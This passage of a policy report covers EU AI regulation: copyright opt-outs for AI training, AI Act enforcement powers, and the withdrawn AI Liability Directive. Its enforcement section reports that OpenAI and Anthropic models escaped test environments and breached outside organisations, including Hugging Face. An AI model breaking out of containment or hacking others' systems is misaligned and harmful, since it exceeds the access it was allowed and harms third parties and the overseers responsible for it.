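The principle she stated to Kyuchyuk goes beyond current law. Under the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive, companies may copy works for "text and data mining" without paying, as long as they have lawful access to the works and the rightsholder has not opted out. The AI Act treats training AI models as a form of text and data mining. A well-known publisher can opt out and then sell a licence, but an illustrator whose pictures circulate on hundreds of websites has much less chance of doing either.

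Virkkunen said the Commission would consider improvements when it evaluated the directive in 2026. This committed her to little, because the directive already provides for a review starting no earlier than 7 June 2026.

So far creators have gained information and a somewhat firmer opt-out. Providers must publish a summary of their training content, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Companies that signed the Code's copyright chapter have agreed to respect machine-readable opt-outs, not to bypass paywalls, to keep their web crawlers off known piracy sites and to give rightsholders a contact for complaints. In December 2025 the Commission began consulting on which technical opt-out signals AI companies should recognise.

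In March 2026, Parliament called for fair payment for creators and fuller disclosure of the works used in training. A novelist may learn from a training-data summary that a company trained its model on large collections of books, but not necessarily that her own book was included. Without knowing this, she has little bargaining power. The fair pay that Virkkunen spoke of still depends on private deals, which favour rightsholders with large catalogues and good lawyers.

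### The first test of enforcement

For the first year after the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, the European Commission could not punish anyone for breaking them. The AI Office used that year to collect information and hold technical talks with providers, according to the Commission. Companies that had models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

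The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to correct problems or reduce risks, and restrict a model's access to the EU market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, and people who work for AI companies can report violations through a confidential whistleblower tool (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

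When the new powers began on 2 August, there was already a hard case to apply them to. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 31 July Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing. Both companies had signed the Code, which requires them to assess four risks, including loss of control and cyberattacks.

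In October the Commission sent the two companies requests for information, asking for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

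Both incidents happened during tests, which makes the AI Act difficult to apply. The Act exempts research and generally does not cover testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers had already questioned in October whether the Act covered these incidents. The law's basic design supports their doubts, because it regulates products that companies offer in Europe and leaves laboratories free to experiment.

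People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act gives this view some support. It requires providers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use, and its exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a test that was meant to stay in a closed environment but reached other organisations' systems. The companies would also have a weaker case if any of the models involved were already on sale when the tests took place.

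The Commission is under pressure from both sides. Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups urged von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use them "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose organisation was among those behind the appeal, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Donald Trump, meanwhile, had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act.

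In October, Virkkunen said the EU would keep enforcing its rules and seek an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). She cited cases from that summer in which AI agents escaped their environments. If the research exemption covers those cases, the AI Office will have little power over a dangerous model until its developer decides to sell it.

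## Why was the AI Liability Directive dropped, and had she said anything about it?

Virkkunen did not mention the AI Liability Directive at her hearing or in her written answers. The Commission had proposed the directive in 2022 to make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. Her only remark on AI and liability was a written promise to examine who is liable when an AI system infringes copyright. Ten weeks after she took office, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Opposition had grown in Parliament, but neither Parliament nor the Council had adopted a position.

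### McGrath's file

Her silence makes sense because the proposal would have changed civil law, which was part of the portfolio of Michael McGrath, the Irish nominee for democracy, justice and the rule of law. The legal affairs committee (JURI), which was handling the proposal in Parliament, asked McGrath about it in its written questions. At Virkkunen's hearing, the committee's chair asked about copyright instead.

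In his answers to the European Parliament's *Questionnaire to the Commissioner-designate Michael McGrath*, McGrath acknowledged gaps in the law on harm caused by AI. He promised to "look closely into the grounds for current divergences" between Parliament and the Council, which left him free to drop the proposal afterwards.

McGrath was vaguer in person on 5 November 2024, a week before Virkkunen's hearing. He said in his opening statement that he would take stock of the work on liability rules for AI, according to the European Parliament's transcript, *Hearing of Michael McGrath Commissioner-designate* (2024). Near the end, Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative, asked whether the directive was still needed now that the EU had the AI Act and new product liability rules. McGrath talked about AI in the courts and the Commission's rule of law reports, but not about liability. Axel Voss, the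 German Christian Democrat who was JURI's lead member on the directive, asked the last question, but it was about investors who fund lawsuits.

### What the directive would have done

Suppose a hiring program rejects a qualified applicant because its developer trained it on poor data. To win compensation, she usually has to prove that someone was at fault, that she suffered a loss and that the fault caused the loss. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an updated text of the directive, AI can make this excessively difficult or even impossible. The applicant would have to show that the poor data caused her rejection, with only a rejection email as evidence. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to keep technical records, but the Commission noted that the Act gives injured people no right to see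 them.

The directive would have helped her get those records. She would first have asked the developer or the employer for them. If they refused, she could have asked a court for an order, even before suing anyone, if she had enough facts to make her claim plausible. The judge could have ordered them to disclose what was necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. If a company she was already suing ignored the order, the judge would have presumed that it had breached the duty in question.

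She would also have had less to prove about the inner workings of the program. The judge would have presumed that the company's fault caused the program's output if three conditions were met:

- The company had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as the AI Act's requirements for training data.
- It was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output.
- The applicant had proved that the output caused her loss.

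The company could then have tried to disprove the connection. Some breaches would not have counted, such as failing to register a system, which does not change how it ranks applicants. The employer could also have been liable if it had ignored the instructions for use or fed the program unsuitable data.

The directive would have helped the applicant only modestly. It created no new right to compensation, so national law would still have decided whether she could recover lost wages. It also would not have applied if a person made the decision after taking the AI's advice. If a recruiter had looked at the program's ranking and then rejected her, the ordinary rules would have applied. The Commission reasoned that in such cases a claimant can trace the harm to a human decision. But a recruiter who follows a flawed ranking may not know why the program ranked an applicant low.

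In 2020, Parliament had asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, which would make them pay for harm even if they had done nothing wrong. Most businesses that responded to the Commission's consultation considered this disproportionate, and the Commission left the question to a later review. It presented its milder proposal as good for business, estimating that clearer and more uniform rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025.

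### How the Commission withdrew it

Parliament put the proposal on hold until the EU had adopted the AI Act, and the Commission updated the text in July 2024. In December, Andreas Schwab and Arba Kokalari, two MEPs from the European People's Party, asked the Commission whether it would reassess the directive to put competitiveness first, according to Vixio's *MEPs Challenge Commission On AI Overregulation* (2024). They also asked how it would protect small companies and start-ups. Voss, the directive's main defender in Parliament, belonged to the same group, as did Virkkunen and von der Leyen, so he could not rely on the group's support.

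In January 2025, Złotowski, who was drafting the opinion of the internal market committee (IMCO), recommended rejecting the directive. He told the committee on 28 January that the EU should first see how the new product liability rules worked (Agence Europe, *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*). Svenja Hahn said that many of the stakeholders she had met knew of no case that existing law would not cover. The Social Democrats and the Left supported the directive. Voss argued that it would bring 27 national liability laws closer together, but he was willing to consider dropping it if it added no value.

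Two weeks later, on 11 February, the Commission adopted its work programme for 2025 and put the directive on the list of proposals to withdraw. It cited "No foreseeable agreement", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commission said it would assess whether to make another proposal or take a different approach.

The Commission may have been right that the talks would fail, but this was a forecast, because they had barely started. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an online record of the proposal's progress, shows that Voss planned to publish his draft report in June 2025 and expected a vote of the full Parliament in February 2026. The Council had held only preliminary discussions, and Poland, which was chairing it at the time, was interested in continuing.

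The announcement came just after US Vice-President JD Vance attacked EU digital rules at an AI summit in Paris. Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat, noted that von der Leyen had met Vance there. Kroet reports in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* that Wölken asked the Commission for its documents on the withdrawal and went to court in July when it did not provide them.

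The timing alone does not show that Vance caused the withdrawal. Members of von der Leyen's own political group had questioned the directive two months earlier, and it was an obvious candidate for withdrawal by a Commission that had promised to simplify EU law. Voss blamed lobbying by large technology companies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association welcomed the decision, so part of the industry wanted it, but this does not show that lobbying caused it.

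Although the proposal was McGrath's responsibility, JURI questioned Virkkunen about the withdrawal on 9 April 2025, a few hours after she presented a new plan for Europe's AI industry. According to Kroet's *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*, Virkkunen told MEPs that member states would have applied the directive differently and that she preferred regulations, which apply directly in every country. She added, "We need to fully implement the AI Act before we propose new rules".

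Voss replied that a true digital single market needed liability rules anyway. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, said he was "very puzzled" by the reasons for the withdrawal, while Hahn supported it. The news service Agence Europe headlined its report *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism from Committee on Legal Affairs*.

Shortly afterwards, Voss and the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei wrote to Virkkunen, McGrath and von der Leyen to ask for an updated directive in the coming package to simplify digital law (Agence Europe, *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI liability directive*). The Commission did not include one in the Digital Omnibus that November.

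Parliament remained divided. On 20 May, IMCO voted 32 to 15 to adopt an opinion rejecting the directive and calling on JURI to do the same, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The Commission confirmed the withdrawal in July and made it official in October.

### Did Virkkunen's reasons hold up?

Virkkunen was right that a directive would have left differences between countries. Each member state writes a directive into its own law, and this one set only minimum rules, so countries could have kept rules more generous to claimants. But withdrawing it left the 27 national systems with less in common than the directive would have, so her objection was a reason to set common liability rules through a different type of law rather than abandon them.

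Parliament already had such an alternative. A September 2024 study by its research service recommended replacing the directive with a regulation on liability for software, and extending the rules to general-purpose AI. Virkkunen told JURI that she favoured regulations but did not propose one on liability. A regulation would have had its own difficulties, because countries define fault and damage differently. The Commission had chosen a directive in 2022 so that each country could fit the new rules into its existing law.

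Her argument for waiting was stronger. The EU had only just revised its product liability rules, and no court had applied them yet. The directive's presumption also relied heavily on AI Act duties that were not yet in force, most of which the Digital Omnibus has since postponed. Peter Craddock, a lawyer at Keller and Heckman, told the IAPP that victims of discrimination by AI could still sue under national law, and that differences between national laws did not usually lead to very different outcomes. EU equality law also helps some victims, because an employer has to disprove discrimination once a job applicant has shown facts that suggest it.

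However, the AI Act cannot replace liability rules. It aims to prevent harm and lets authorities fine companies, but a fine does not compensate the rejected applicant. Equality law does not help her if the program simply misread her CV. Hahn's point that stakeholders knew of no case that wasn't covered proves little, because people who cannot find out why a program rejected them are unlikely to bring a case.

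The think tank CEPS (2025) warned that fragmented liability law would also favour the largest technology companies, which can afford the lawyers. That would conflict with Virkkunen's promise to help smaller European firms compete. Waiting made sense for the presumption, which depended on untested duties, but less sense for the disclosure of evidence, because claimants need evidence before their cases can show where the law falls short.

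### What protects claimants now

The main EU law on compensation for harm caused by AI is now the revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product. The Commission had designed the two directives to complement each other, and they differ in several ways:

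| | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be liable | Anyone at fault, including an employer that uses the system | Mainly the manufacturer; in some cases importers, sellers and others |
| What the claimant must prove | Fault, damage and a causal link, with help from the presumptions | A defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault |
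| Harm covered | Whatever national law compensates | Death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data outside professional use |
| Who can claim | People and organisations | People only |

The revised directive contains versions of both tools in the withdrawn proposal. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. Someone injured by an AI-controlled lawnmower could be better off than under the withdrawn proposal, because they would not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault.

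The revised directive does not help the rejected job applicant or someone whom an AI system wrongly refuses a loan. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses such as missed wages, and it does not make an employer liable merely for using a defective program. Yet Virkkunen's examples of high-risk AI included hiring and lending. People harmed by such systems still have to rely on national liability law, equality law and data protection law.

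Even for physical injuries, the new protection applies only to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules will continue to govern older ones. If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, an injured person there generally cannot use the directive against a private company and has to wait for the national law.

In July 2025, the month the Commission confirmed the withdrawal, Parliament published *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study that JURI had requested. Bertolini called for a regime that would make a single operator responsible for high-risk AI. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*, he concluded that neither the revised Product Liability Directive nor the withdrawn proposal dealt adequately with the risks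 of such systems, and recommended strict liability. A law like this could spare the job applicant from having to prove fault or work out which company to sue, depending on the kinds of loss it covered. The Commission's spokesperson said it would draw lessons from the negotiations, but did not commit to a new proposal.
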